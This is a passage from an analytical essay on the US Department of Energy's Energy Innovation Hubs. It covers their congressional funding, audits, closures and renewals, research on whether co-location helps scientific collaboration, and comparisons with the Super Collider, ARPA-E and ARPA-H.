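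A month later, the two appropriations committees disagreed, and neither gave a reason. *Senate Report 112-164*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee, includes the $20 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2012) recommended "no funds" for the hub.

The House committee matched DOE's request for every other part of the office's research, so the hub was the only research it cut from the request. But DOE had already lowered its request for those other parts by about $16 million compared with 2012, including $9.6 million from smart grid research and $5 million from energy storage. The committee accepted these reductions and refused the hub as well. In 2009 it had given the office the total it asked for. This time the office had in effect offered cuts to existing work to make room for a hub, and under the committee's figures it would have received neither the hub nor the money it had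 given up.

The House and Senate never took their disagreement to a normal conference. Instead, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly continues the previous year's funding, and President Obama signed it on 26 March 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service, it kept energy and water accounts at their 2012 level, with some exceptions and subject to the across-the-board cuts known as sequestration. A hub that had not existed in 2012 had no funding to continue, so the House's refusal prevailed more or less by default.

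The Senate's support was weakening too. In May 2013 Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, the senior Republican on the Senate's energy and water subcommittee, said that he supported DOE's research hubs but that the electricity systems hub "is not as promising as others". The American Geosciences Institute's *Department of Energy Appropriations*, which summarises the hearing, gives no reason for his doubt. He may have shared the old concern that hubs overlapped with other programmes. Hoffman had told the House that ARPA-E was already pursuing a wide variety of new power electronics, some of which her office might later develop for the grid, so a sceptic could ask what a hub would add. DOE never got the hub, and by 2015 it had only four hubs, none of which worked on the grid.

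The existing hubs did much better in the same budget round. Both committees provided the full $24.2 million each for the sunlight and battery hubs, according to AIP's *FY 2013 Appropriations Committee Reports* (2012). The House committee also provided the full $24.6 million for the modelling hub, but it cut DOE's request for the EFRCs by $20 million and its request for basic energy research as a whole by $142 million.

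The Senate committee was equally generous to the buildings and critical materials hubs, although it found parts of DOE's budget document "nearly devoid of usable information". DOE had not listed how much it wanted for either hub. House appropriators had treated vague plans as a reason to withhold money in 2009, but the Senate committee now got the figures from DOE, funded both hubs, and demanded a better document the next year.

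### What the auditors found

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General examined the first three hubs between June 2012 and September 2013. It reported that by the end of that period DOE had committed $606 million to five hubs, of which Congress had appropriated $226.9 million. DOE was relying on future Congresses for the other $379 million, more than three-fifths of what it had promised.

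The auditors had no material concerns about the hubs' operations. They found that DOE had chosen the hubs through a rigorous review and approved their management plans, and that the hubs reported meeting their goals on time.

Much of the criticism was about food. The buildings hub had spent $50,157 in a year and a half on working lunches on 52 occasions and refreshments on another 48. The modelling hub had spent $53,315 on group meals and refreshments in just under two years. The sunlight hub provided food less often, but spent $123,808 on two conferences for its whole staff. Even with all of the sunlight hub's conference costs included, the sums in question came to about $261,000, or just over 0.1 per cent of what Congress had appropriated. The buildings and sunlight hubs returned $14,933 of this.

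The lunches mattered mainly because DOE had not known about them. Its officials usually saw only summaries of what the hubs spent, and in one case a contract specialist had approved meals in advance without asking for an estimate of the total cost. Chu had wanted hub leaders to spend money without constantly asking DOE for approval. The auditors accepted that such meetings had benefits but wanted DOE to review the bills. The Office of Science agreed to look for savings but defended the sunlight hub's conferences because it thought scientists needed to meet in person.

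The missing paperwork was potentially more serious. Reviewers had to sign a form stating that they had no conflict of interest before they helped award a hub worth up to $122 million. The nuclear office could not produce the forms for one outside reviewer and three federal panel members. The renewables office had none for its federal employees or for three outside reviewers. DOE officials said they had collected the forms but had not kept them in the files. The auditors saw no sign of an actual conflict, but without the forms DOE could not prove there had been none.

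The audit tested DOE's management and provided little evidence about the quality of the research, so a hub could pass it and still be struggling.

### The end of the buildings hub

One of the three audited hubs closed within two years. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee's energy panel, said in June 2015 that the buildings hub "was dissolved" because of its cost, poor performance and lack of clear goals (House Science Committee, *Department of Energy Oversight*, 2015). AIP's *House Hearing Finds Support for DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2015) gives much the same reasons.

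This is hard to reconcile with an audit that found the hubs meeting their goals on time. Most likely, the auditors relied on what the hubs reported. If a hub's goals are unclear, it can meet its milestones without achieving much. The auditors mentioned that outside reviews had led to plans for better milestones at "a number of Hubs", so the problem was not entirely hidden.

The buildings hub's extra duties in regional development may also have blurred its goals, although neither Weber nor AIP blamed them.

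Chu had told Congress in 2009 that DOE would not renew a hub automatically, and in this case it did not. Weber drew a similar lesson. He wanted DOE to justify any new hub to Congress, and any law on the hubs to let the department "efficiently close down projects" that were failing.

### A friendly hearing and a slow law

Weber was otherwise supportive, calling this kind of collaborative research "just plain old common sense". The senior Democrat on the panel, Alan Grayson of Florida, hoped that Congress would give the hubs the money they needed. DOE was spending about $90 million a year on the four remaining hubs. AIP described the hearing as low-key and less than ninety minutes long.

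The hearing was not a demanding test. All four witnesses were hub directors, and no outside expert was there to question one director's claim that a hub could do in two years what would ordinarily take twenty. The main dissent came from Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, who criticised the modelling hub for working on what he considered an old technology.

Weber liked the modelling hub for the same reason. Its software could help predict how parts of existing reactors would age, which mattered to owners who wanted to run their plants for 60 or even 80 years. One such plant, the South Texas Project, was near his district. By 2015, at least one hub had a product that a member of Congress could connect to jobs and electricity in his area.

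The Bell Labs comparison was also still in use. In *Opening Statement*, Eddie Bernice Johnson (2015), the senior Democrat on the full committee, told the hearing that the hubs followed the model of "legendary research institutions like Bell Laboratories", which had largely disappeared from private industry. She praised the hubs as large teams from many disciplines.

Congress had still not passed a law setting up the hubs. According to BillTrack50 (2015), Grayson introduced a bill in April 2015 that would have directed DOE to make awards to consortia, but it died in January 2017. The science committee also added the bill's text to a larger research bill in 2015. Congress did not authorize the hubs until September 2018, in the Department of Energy Research and Innovation Act.

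Appropriators had been paying for hubs for almost nine years by the time the law passed, so it was more a recognition of an existing programme than a change of mind. Attitudes had already shifted. In a letter about the 2018 budget to Simpson, who by then chaired the energy and water subcommittee, a group of Members of Congress thanked House appropriators for funding four "existing and complementary approaches" to energy research, including the hubs and ARPA-E. In 2009 House appropriators had worried that these two programmes were redundant.

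### Hubs that outlived their limit

Grayson also asked what would happen to a successful hub after ten years, when DOE's policy was to end it. He liked the limit because it created urgency, but thought a hub with promising research might deserve more time.

DOE has since continued the sunlight and battery research with new awards. The first sunlight hub finished its ten years in 2020, and two new consortia succeeded it. Caltech, which led the old hub, leads one of them, with a $60 million award. In 2024 DOE announced $125 million over five years for two battery teams, according to UC Santa Barbara's *A new aqueous battery research collaboration to advance clean energy*. Argonne, which led the first battery hub, leads one team, and Stanford leads the other with the SLAC laboratory.

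The critical materials hub kept its identity when the Department of Energy (2023) renewed it for a third phase, at up to $30 million a year for five years. In July 2009, DOE had expected to grant third terms extremely rarely.

The modelling hub's chances of a successor were less clear. It began in 2010, so under the same limit it would have ended in 2020.

These renewals make the hubs look more permanent than Chu's design suggested. DOE reopened the competition for the sunlight and battery hubs, but the old lead institutions, Caltech and Argonne, each won one of the new awards. They may simply have had the best teams, but an institution that wins a hub can also build up experience, equipment and staff that help it win again.

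### The hubs in 2025 and 2026

DOE was still funding hubs on at least three subjects in 2026: fuels from sunlight, batteries and critical materials. It gives the funding figures for the first two in its 2027 request for Basic Energy Sciences, the part of the Office of Science that pays for them.

| | 2025 law | 2026 law | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery hubs | $25.9 million | $25.9 million | $25.9 million |
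| Sunlight hubs | $20.8 million | $20.8 million | $20.8 million |
| EFRCs | $130 million | $130 million | $118.6 million |
| Photochemistry and biochemistry research | $99.7 million | $86.0 million | $30.8 million |

The budget request would keep the hubs' funding flat while cutting deeply elsewhere. AAU, an association of leading research universities, puts the cut to research in Basic Energy Sciences at 38 per cent. Photochemistry and biochemistry research, which includes ordinary grants on solar fuels, would lose almost two-thirds of its budget. House appropriators had once feared that the hubs would be redundant, but this request would keep them and eliminate much of the research around them.

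DOE has also changed how it justifies the hubs. In 2024 it said the battery teams would help decarbonise transport and bring clean energy onto the grid. In its 2027 budget request, under a President with very different energy policies, DOE stresses that the sunlight hubs could reduce the need for rare-earth elements. It also links these hubs to the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. Research on a broad scientific problem is evidently easier to continue under a new administration than a climate policy.

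House appropriators' 2027 bill would give Basic Energy Sciences $2.78 billion, about $633 million more than the President requested, according to AGU (2026), the association of earth and space scientists. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows the same pattern for the whole Office of Science, with $1.39 billion more than the request. With that much extra money, the appropriators had little reason to cut hubs that DOE wanted to keep.

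There is no clear sign that DOE has ended any of the current awards early. Outside reviewers recommended both sunlight teams for renewal in 2025. DOE refers to the battery "award" in the singular, but this is probably just loose wording, because it chose two teams in 2024 and is still asking for enough money to fund both. Each team was to get half of the $125 million, as Energy-Storage.news' *Stanford, Argonne National Lab lead US DOE-funded hubs* reports for Argonne's. At $12.5 million a year each, the two teams would need $25 million, slightly less than DOE's request.

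The critical materials hub is also active. Its director, Lograsso (2026), testified about it to the House in April. By July it involved more than 250 researchers, nine national laboratories, 17 universities and 20 industry partners (Lograsso, 2026, *Critical Materials Innovation Hub Overview*). In August it awarded $10 million to research projects, including some on recovering gallium from industrial waste (Department of Energy, *DOE’s Critical Materials Innovation Hub Awards $10 Million for Early-Stage Research*).

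Its budget may be less secure, because it has depended on DOE's applied offices. According to AGU's figures, the 2027 request would cut the Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation by 63 per cent, and the House bill would cut it by 39 per cent. But the hub's subject is popular in Washington, and the hub could do better than the office as a whole.

After adjusting for inflation, all these hubs are smaller relative to Chu's than their budgets suggest. US consumer prices have risen by about half since 2009, so the $25 million a year he wanted for one hub would now be more than $37 million. A battery team gets about a third of that. The three subjects together can receive at most about $77 million a year, roughly a quarter of what eight hubs would have cost in today's money.

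The hubs' work is also narrower than Chu intended. DOE now describes the sunlight and battery hubs as fundamental research. The critical materials hub does early applied work, at levels 2 to 4 of the nine-level technology readiness scale. Congress has kept funding hubs under the same name, but they cover only part of the gap that Chu set out to close.

### Four topics out of eight

Half of the topics on Chu's list eventually got a hub, and two of them still have one.

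| Topic in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fuels from Sunlight | Hub from 2010; two successors still running |
| Batteries and Energy Storage | Hub funded from 2012; two new teams chosen in 2024 |
| Modeling and Simulation | Hub from 2010, with a ten-year limit |
| Energy Efficient Building Systems Design | Hub from 2010; closed by June 2015 |
| Grid Materials, Devices and Systems | No hub; DOE's later electricity systems hub also failed |
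| Solar Electricity | No hub |
| Extreme Materials | No hub |
| Carbon Capture and Storage | No hub |

Congress agreed to the battery and critical materials hubs when the first three had barely begun, so results do not explain why it added them. Results seem to have mattered more for whether a hub survived, since the buildings hub closed after performing poorly and DOE put the sunlight teams through outside review before renewing them. But members of Congress mostly heard about results from DOE and the hubs' own directors, so avoiding obvious failure was probably more important for a hub than proving success.

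Spreading the work among many partners is also a weak explanation. The buildings hub had the broadest local coalition and was the first to close, while the first sunlight hub, based entirely in California, lasted its full ten years. Members cared about benefits at home, as Weber's interest in the South Texas Project suggests, but one useful product could provide those benefits without dozens of partners. Wide membership may help more now. In February 2026 the Energy Sciences Coalition asked Congress to "maintain and grow" the hubs along with other large research centres, and a hub with 17 universities has many supporters who could make similar requests.

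Familiarity fits the record best, if that means familiarity with a particular hub. Once a hub existed, both chambers tended to give it what DOE asked for, even when they were cutting the programmes around it or complaining about DOE's paperwork. Congress had much less trust in the general idea of a hub. By 2013 Congress had been funding hubs for more than three years, and Alexander said he supported them, yet the electricity systems hub still could not get its first $20 million.

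## Did giving up the single site cost the hubs anything?

Spreading each hub over several institutions probably did some harm, but there is no good evidence that it decided which hubs succeeded. Outside reviewers traced the weaker hubs' troubles to unclear goals and poor management, and did not mention distance. Studies of other scientists suggest that working close together helps them find partners and think up projects, but matters less once they know each other.

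### What was nearness supposed to do?

Chu expected a single site to speed up decisions and bring science and engineering together. The Department of Energy wrote on its 2010 web page that the leaders of the wartime laboratories and Bell Labs had understood "the necessity of close-quarters give-and-take" between basic researchers and people developing technology. In a solar fuels laboratory, for example, an engineer down the corridor could tell a chemist the same day that a promising catalyst would corrode inside a real device, while a chemist at a separate institution might find out months later.

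The argument that a single site speeds up decisions is weaker, because DOE also wanted hub directors to have the authority to act quickly. A director without that authority will be slow even in one building. If a single-site hub made decisions faster than scattered hubs, that would be little evidence that the site was the reason, unless the directors of the scattered hubs had just as much authority.

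DOE never properly tested whether working in one building helped the hubs. A proper test would have given several teams the same problem, budget and kind of director, and chosen at random which teams worked in one building. If Chu was right, the teams in one building would have abandoned failing approaches sooner, their engineers would have joined projects earlier, and industry would eventually have taken up more of their technology. Without such a test, the evidence comes from reviews of the hubs and research on other scientists.

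### What reviewers and directors reported

A task force of scientists and executives reviewed the hubs and DOE's other new programmes in the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Task Force Report to Support the Evaluation of New Funding Constructs* (2014). It found good work at some hubs and "weaker performance" at others, which it blamed on poorly defined problems, uneven project management by DOE, and universities that were not used to running large projects. The members had spoken to the directors of all the hubs, so they could have heard if distance was causing serious trouble.

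The task force did call for a hub to have a senior "on-site leader" whom other scientists respected, and thought this mattered more for larger and more practical projects. This supports part of Chu's design, but a leader can be on site at the main laboratory while many of the staff are elsewhere.

The nuclear modelling hub, CASL, worked in roughly this way. CASL's *One-Roof Culture* describes a "virtual one-roof" approach, with the leadership team in one place and satellite offices at the partners' sites. April Lewis, who developed the hub's video laboratory, said that breakthroughs occur "when smart people are challenging one another face to face", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2013). She was describing a system for doing this over long distances, so she evidently thought a good video link could come close enough to meeting in person.

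By 2015 Westinghouse was using CASL's software to check its own calculations for a new reactor, and when the hub's ten-year mission ended, the software was licensed and in use. In a presentation on its methods, CASL attributed its agility to having one lead institution with authority over resources, but said this did not guarantee success. The director of the buildings hub also had the job of supporting what worked and ending what did not, according to Scientific American's *Can a "Hub" Boost Building Energy Efficiency Efforts?*, but that hub still performed poorly.

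The sunlight hub, split between Pasadena and Berkeley, is a better test of Chu's theory because it had to build a physical device. Its director, Harry Atwater, told the House Science Committee in 2015 that the hub had met its main five-year goal, a device that made hydrogen from sunlight ten times more efficiently than plants store energy. He partly credited a team of basic and applied researchers from across the hub, who built prototypes quickly to see what worked. The hub achieved this mixture, which Chu wanted, without putting everyone at one site. But it might have done better with a single site, and much of the mixing may have taken place within each location.

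The other directors at the hearing also described quick decisions. George Crabtree's battery hub had 150 researchers at 14 institutions and held daily meetings. In its first two and a half years, it dropped one of its candidate technologies, lithium-oxygen batteries. Alex King, of the critical materials hub, said his researchers had shown an industrial partner 12 compounds for green lighting and learned that the company would never consider nine of them. He estimated that this saved 15 years of testing. A shared building might have made it easier to talk to the right company, but it wasn't necessary.

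Crabtree did mention one benefit of being close. Johnson Controls, which might manufacture the hub's batteries, was across the state line from Argonne, so his team went there "quite often" and spent three full days discussing what a useful prototype would look like. All the directors had an interest in praising their own hubs, but this detail is more believable than most because it didn't make the consortium model look better.

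### The price of two meetings

In 2013, auditors complained about the sunlight hub's two staff conferences that cost $123,808. The Office of Science thought their draft implied that the hub should not have held the conferences at all. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, the Office of Science agreed that video was essential for long-distance meetings but argued that gathering in person allows spontaneous conversations and passes on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down.

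The auditors replied that they had meant only to point out a possible saving, not to rule out meeting in person, and they changed the final text. They also cited the nuclear office, which said that the modelling hub had already saved money by replacing some meetings with technology. Two offices in the same department drew opposite lessons from their hubs, perhaps because people can share software over a network more easily than laboratory technique.

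Each conference cost about $62,000, or a quarter of one per cent of the $25 million that a hub expected to spend in a year, so travel was a trivial expense. If the Office of Science was right about tacit knowledge, the hub lost more from what its two halves failed to learn from each other during the rest of the year, which an audit of receipts could not measure. The office was defending its hub, but its argument was also a good one for Chu's original single-site design.

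### What happened when laboratories moved

The effect of proximity on collaboration is hard to measure because scientists usually choose their neighbours. Two groups that collaborate and share a floor may have asked for those offices because they already wanted to work together. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided much of this problem by studying the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move between 1997 and 2014. The laboratories often moved at short notice and had little say in where they went.

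Catalini compared the same pairs of laboratories before and after the moves, using 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs in the same building and separated 248. Sharing a building raised the likelihood of joint research 3.5 times. Separating pairs that had been neighbours had no significant effect, which suggests that being close mainly helps people find each other. Clancy, who writes a newsletter on innovation research, draws the same conclusion from this and other work.

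The effect is large, but joint papers were very rare to begin with. Only 0.4 per cent of all pairs published together in any one year, so even a 3.5-fold rise would leave the figure under 2 per cent. When neighbours did work together, they were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter for citations, but they also seem to have produced more weak papers. Catalini's explanation is that nearness makes it easy both to improve a good idea and to pursue a poor one.

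The members of a hub consortium have already found each other by the time they write a proposal, so they rely less on a shared building to meet. But a proposal brings together only the people its leaders thought of, and Chu was also hoping for useful meetings that nobody had planned. The separated laboratories in Paris also came to work on less similar subjects, which would do more harm in a hub than in a university because a hub's members are supposed to be solving one problem.

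The study also suggests that sharing a campus may not be enough. The laboratories at Jussieu were on average only 170 metres apart, but being in the same building made a difference. DOE's July 2009 phrase, "one building", fits this evidence better than the "central location" the department later asked for.

Short meetings may provide some of the same benefit. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2017), who put randomly chosen scientists from one university in a room for 90 minutes to share information. Those who had met were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together. This gives some support to the Office of Science's defence of its conferences, at least as a way of starting new work.

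### Distance, institutions and new ideas

A consortium has to coordinate across institutions as well as across distance. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects did better when their members divided responsibility clearly and passed knowledge to one another. Putting everyone in one building would help them share knowledge, but it would not settle who was responsible for what. The hub partners would still have had separate payrolls and DOE contracts.

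Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied distance on a much larger scale, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on. Scores run from −1 to 1. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero. Lin, Frey and Wu calculated how often teams' work scored above zero.

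| | Team in one city | Team far apart | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, simple comparison | 28% | 22% | 21% |
| Papers, similar teams and authors | 20.4% | 19.5% | 4% |
| Patents, simple comparison | 67% | 55% | 18% |
| Patents, similar teams and authors | 58.2% | 56.5% | 3% |

Most of the gap disappears once the comparison allows for field, period, team size and the people involved, and the remainder is small. The sunlight hub had published about 200 papers by 2015. At these rates, distance would have meant about two fewer disruptive papers (200 × 0.009). This is only a rough guide, since hub papers are not average papers and Chu wanted working technology more than publications.

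More worryingly, the same study found that scientists helped to conceive the research less often in remote teams. In a sample of 89,575 papers that state each author's contribution, the same scientists did so 63 per cent of the time in local teams and 51 per cent in remote ones, while their share of the experiments hardly changed. Junior scientists seem to lose most. In remote teams, two authors were less likely to plan the work together if one had far more citations than the other, but in local teams the gap made almost no difference. A scattered hub might therefore carry out a plan well but, unlike the Bell Labs that Chu remembered, give its young scientists less of a part in making it.

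Other researchers dispute both the measure and the trend. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, show that the standard disruption score falls automatically as papers cite more references. They study team size, but the score could also mislead about distance if remote teams cite more references. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had already argued that larger teams still score lower after allowing for the number of references.

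The disagreement over the trend matters more for the hubs. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) studied more than ten million teams and found that distance had been a disadvantage on average. But the University of Oxford's *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* reports that remote teams have been more likely to make breakthroughs since 2010, and credits better tools such as Zoom and Slack. Carl Benedikt Frey also worked on the study by Lin and colleagues, which found a penalty in every period. The hubs began work in 2010, so it is unclear whether they faced the old disadvantage or whether it had begun to fade.

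### What the consortia gained

The best argument for a consortium is that it can choose from more people. Crabtree told the House committee that his hub looked for the best researcher in each area and avoided duplication. A single laboratory would have had to persuade those people to move or do without some of them. Scientists are also less likely to form partnerships with distant colleagues on their own. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that the effect of distance on international collaboration has generally grown over time. An award that pays people to work together can overcome some of this reluctance.

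Partners also brought equipment and information that a new laboratory could not have bought with $10 million. The sunlight hub used powerful x-ray sources at Berkeley and Stanford to study its materials. The modelling hub had Oak Ridge's supercomputers, and its industrial partners supplied data and shared the costs. The hub tested its software on a working nuclear plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, one of its members.

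Using partners' laboratories was usually cheaper at the start. But the sunlight hub fitted out a new laboratory at each of its two main sites, so it may have paid twice for some things that a single site would have needed only once. The task force's advice on cost had little to do with layout. It recommended building up a new hub's budget gradually, because it thought making the hub spend a fixed sum every year from the beginning was wasteful.

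A consortium should also be easier to close, because its members can take their staff back and DOE isn't left with an empty building. The buildings hub partly supports this. After the 2014 spending bill stopped calling it a hub, DOE and Penn State reduced it to a $10 million consortium and moved its work into DOE's ordinary programmes. But consortia also become hard to replace. The officials who oversaw the hubs opposed reopening the competition for a whole hub after five years, because its team and facilities had taken so much time and money to build.

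### Why the hubs cannot settle the question

The first group had only five hubs, each working on a different problem, and none had all its researchers in one place. Each team also chose its own layout. A group writing software could spread out more easily than a group building a device, so comparing the hubs' results would partly mean comparing their subjects. The buildings hub had two sites and failed, but the sunlight hub also had two sites and won a second term.

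DOE did not collect the information that might have helped answer this question. The auditors found that the nuclear office had set performance measures for its hub, while the Office of Science and the renewables office had not. *Modeling and Simulation Energy Innovation Hub First Annual Review Report* (Larzelere, Cook and Furstenau, 2011) checked whether the modelling hub was following the management plan in its proposal. A hub could pass such a review without anyone asking whether a different layout would have worked better.

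The Bioenergy Research Centers offer the nearest thing to a fair comparison. All three had the same budget and very similar goals, but the one led by Lawrence Berkeley worked in a single location, while the task force called the one led by Oak Ridge "highly distributed". The task force considered the centres good examples of their kind, and DOE renewed all three in 2012.

If dispersal did great harm, the harm should have been visible at Oak Ridge's centre. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed, because DOE reviewed the centres separately until their third year, and renewal showed only that each had done well enough to continue. The task force wanted a single committee to review all three periodically so that DOE could compare them.

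## Is this how Congress usually treats a new central laboratory?

Spreading a hub over several institutions may have done little for its science, but it could still have helped win support in Congress, where members want money for their own districts. This argument is stronger for a laboratory that costs billions of dollars than for a hub that costs $25 million a year. In four other federal projects, location sometimes caused a lot of quarrelling, but rising costs and a change of president did the serious damage.

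### Who gains and who pays

Members of Congress answer to voters in fairly small areas and want to win re-election, so they favour programmes that bring a visible benefit home while taxpayers everywhere share the cost. Political scientists call this distributive politics. A laboratory on one site offers that benefit to a single state, and the other 49 help to pay for it.

The effect of adding sites is easy to work out. Suppose all 50 states share the cost of a $25 million hub equally, at $0.5 million each, and that members count only the money:

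- One host state: it gains 25 − 0.5 = $24.5 million, and 49 states lose $0.5 million each.
- Eight host states: each gains (25 ÷ 8) − 0.5 = $2.6 million, and 42 states lose $0.5 million each.
- Twenty-six host states: each gains (25 ÷ 26) − 0.5 = just under $0.5 million, and 24 states lose $0.5 million each.

The nuclear modelling hub is close to the second case, because its ten main members had their headquarters in eight states, which had 16 senators. If the whole hub had been at Oak Ridge, only Tennessee's two senators would have had a local reason to defend it. But 16 senators are far from a majority, and each had much less at stake than Tennessee's two would have had.

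Counting states can also mislead. The sunlight hub's named institutions were all in California, which had two senators but 53 House members.

Judging by these sums, a single-site hub should also meet little opposition, since few senators would organise against a programme that cost their state only half a million dollars a year. The more serious threat to a hub was competition from other programmes in the same spending bill, such as the reactor research and harbour works that House appropriators preferred in 2009. An $11 billion project, split equally, would cost each state $220 million, which senators would find much harder to ignore.

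In *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll looked at how these incentives change over a project's life. They argued that projects to commercialise a technology are a relatively poor way to hand out local benefits, but are hard to stop once they have begun. Politicians then have reasons to rush the research, build something visible, and continue after the likely results no longer justify the cost. They may also redefine the goal so that commercial success matters less.

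*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examined six programmes: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Cohen told Anne Michaud, in *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the satellites had been worth their cost, though solar cells were also a technical success. She called the other four programmes failures because the government did not change course when it learned they probably would not work.

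Her main example was Clinch River, a demonstration breeder reactor in Tennessee. She said it was clear by 1975 that the expected demand for breeder reactors would not come. The government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years and cut back on research as the cost rose. The project lasted partly because it gave work to subcontractors all over the country, so spreading the work can protect a programme even when it should end.

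According to The American Prospect, Cohen and Noll also thought that arguments about costs and benefits matter most while Congress is deciding whether to start a programme, and that pork-barrel pressure is strongest later, when there are jobs to lose. This fits the hubs quite well. Before any hub had staff, House appropriators argued about overlap and vague planning, not about which state would benefit. Once the hubs existed, Congress mostly kept funding them, apart from the buildings hub.

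### ARPA-E had no laboratory to place

Congress authorized ARPA-E in the 2007 America COMPETES Act, but the agency began operating only when the 2009 stimulus gave it $400 million. It is a useful comparison because it gives grants to projects anywhere in the country and has no research site for states to fight over. If geography had been the main obstacle to the hubs in 2009, appropriators should have found ARPA-E easier to support.

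Appropriators gave ARPA-E nothing in the same bill that cut the hubs. DOE had asked for $10 million, the first budget request for ARPA-E. AIP's *FY 2010 DOE Office of Science Appropriations Bill* (2009) reports that both chambers left the money out without comment, and that the final report did not mention the agency. Appropriators may have thought that ARPA-E had enough for now, since $10 million would have added only 2.5 per cent to its stimulus money. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that they disliked the agency, but it does show that Congress could refuse money even when it was open to every state.

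The stimulus also let ARPA-E choose projects and show some early work before it depended on the yearly energy bill, through which Congress began to fund it in 2011. Chu, by contrast, had to win ordinary appropriations for the hubs before any of them existed.

### The Super Collider before and after Texas

At first sight, the Superconducting Super Collider best matches the theory. It was to be a particle accelerator in an underground ring 87 kilometres round, more than three times as long as the one at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Twenty-five states were competing for it in late 1987, with 36 proposed sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bizarre Marriage of Science, Politics*. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico senator who supported the project, suggested delaying the choice of site until Congress had secured the money. He warned that "the broad support may dwindle" when states learned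 that they had lost.

Another senator told the physicist Steven Weinberg that a hundred senators supported the collider, but that only two would once a site was chosen. In a 2012 essay quoted by Jacobs (2012), Weinberg wrote that this "wasn't far wrong".

DOE announced on 10 November 1988 that it had chosen Waxahachie, Texas, as the site for the Superconducting Super Collider (Westfall, 1989, *The Site Contest for Fermilab*). Time reported that senators from several losing states, led by Dennis DeConcini of Arizona, complained to President Reagan and called for an investigation. Congress did not turn against the project straight away. The votes below all took place after the choice of Texas. They are taken from *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016), from Physics Today, and from two AIP bulletins, *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993) and *House Vote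 on Termination of the SSC* (1993).

| Vote | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1989 | 331 | 92 | 78% |
| Senate, 1991 | 62 | 37 | 63% |
| House, 24 June 1993 | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| House, 19 October 1993 | 143 | 282 | 34% |

The senator's forecast was badly wrong for at least three years. Even at the end, in October 1993, at least 113 of the 143 House members who voted for the collider represented states other than Texas, since Texas had only 30 seats.

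The collider's estimated cost had more than doubled in the meantime. DOE's estimate was $4.4 billion when Texas won, and The Christian Science Monitor's *SSC CHRONOLOGY* puts it at $8.25 billion by 1990. By October 1993 the Energy Secretary was telling Congress that the collider would cost a little less than $11 billion. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) also lists the budget deficit and the lack of foreign money and of an accounting system that could track the spending as reasons for the cancellation. Of the 113 newly elected House members who voted, 81 opposed the project, and many of them had promised to cut the budget.

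House and Senate negotiators ended the project on 21 October 1993, after the government and Texas had spent about $2 billion. They redirected $640 million of construction money to closing it down, according to AIP's *It’s Over* (1993). Weinberg, quoted in Physics Today's *Steven Weinberg in the New York Review of Books* (2012), thought costs rose mainly because Congress never provided enough money in any year to keep construction on schedule.

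Location may still have made the collider easier to cancel. AIP noted that the space station had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs, in more places, and Congress kept it. Members with nothing at stake in Texas had little reason to defend an expensive project in a bad year. Even with its wider support, the station had survived in the House that June by only one vote.

The contest for the site also made the collider more expensive. Many physicists wanted to build it at Fermilab, an existing accelerator laboratory near Chicago. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building at a new site in Texas added about $2 billion, including the cost of assembling a new staff. Senior physicists with permanent posts elsewhere were reluctant to move to the Dallas area. This is clearer evidence of this recruiting problem than anything in the hubs' record. To make up part of the shortage,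 the collider's managers hired engineers from the defence industry, who clashed with the physicists over how to run the project.

Riordan argues that DOE could hardly have avoided the contest, because no government could have given a single laboratory a project costing more than $5 billion and promising over 2,000 jobs. He thinks an upgrade costing less than $1 billion might have gone directly to Fermilab. The competition won the collider supporters in 25 states, but it also led to a site without a laboratory, and the extra cost gave opponents one of their best arguments.

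Losing such a contest does not always turn states against the winner. Westfall notes that 46 states competed for Fermilab and that DOE copied the procedure for the Super Collider. Congress paid for Fermilab even though 45 of those states lost, and the laboratory still had more than 2,100 staff in 2023.

### ARPA-H and its fifty states

Congress followed something like Domenici's advice with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds risky medical research. President Biden asked for the agency in 2021. Congress provided $1 billion in its spending law for 2022, before anyone had settled where the agency would be or exactly how it would work.

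By that July at least ten states were competing for the headquarters, according to Roll Call's *Lobbying ramps up around new health agency headquarters* (2022). The contest made allies of some political opponents, such as Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, and Cori Bush, a progressive House member from the same state. Richard Burr of North Carolina, who helped write the Senate's bill on the agency, said he had signed his state's letter "only because it seemed like every other state had a letter out there". Two universities that together spent almost $500,000 on lobbying that year listed ARPA-H among the subjects they lobbied on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Research Money Bonanza Spurs Contest to Host New Federal Agency*.

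States were competing for an office that the agency described as "small by design". ARPA-H's programme managers would travel around the country and fund research elsewhere, so the location of its headquarters mattered much less to its science than the location of a laboratory would. The states wanted the prestige and the companies that might settle nearby.

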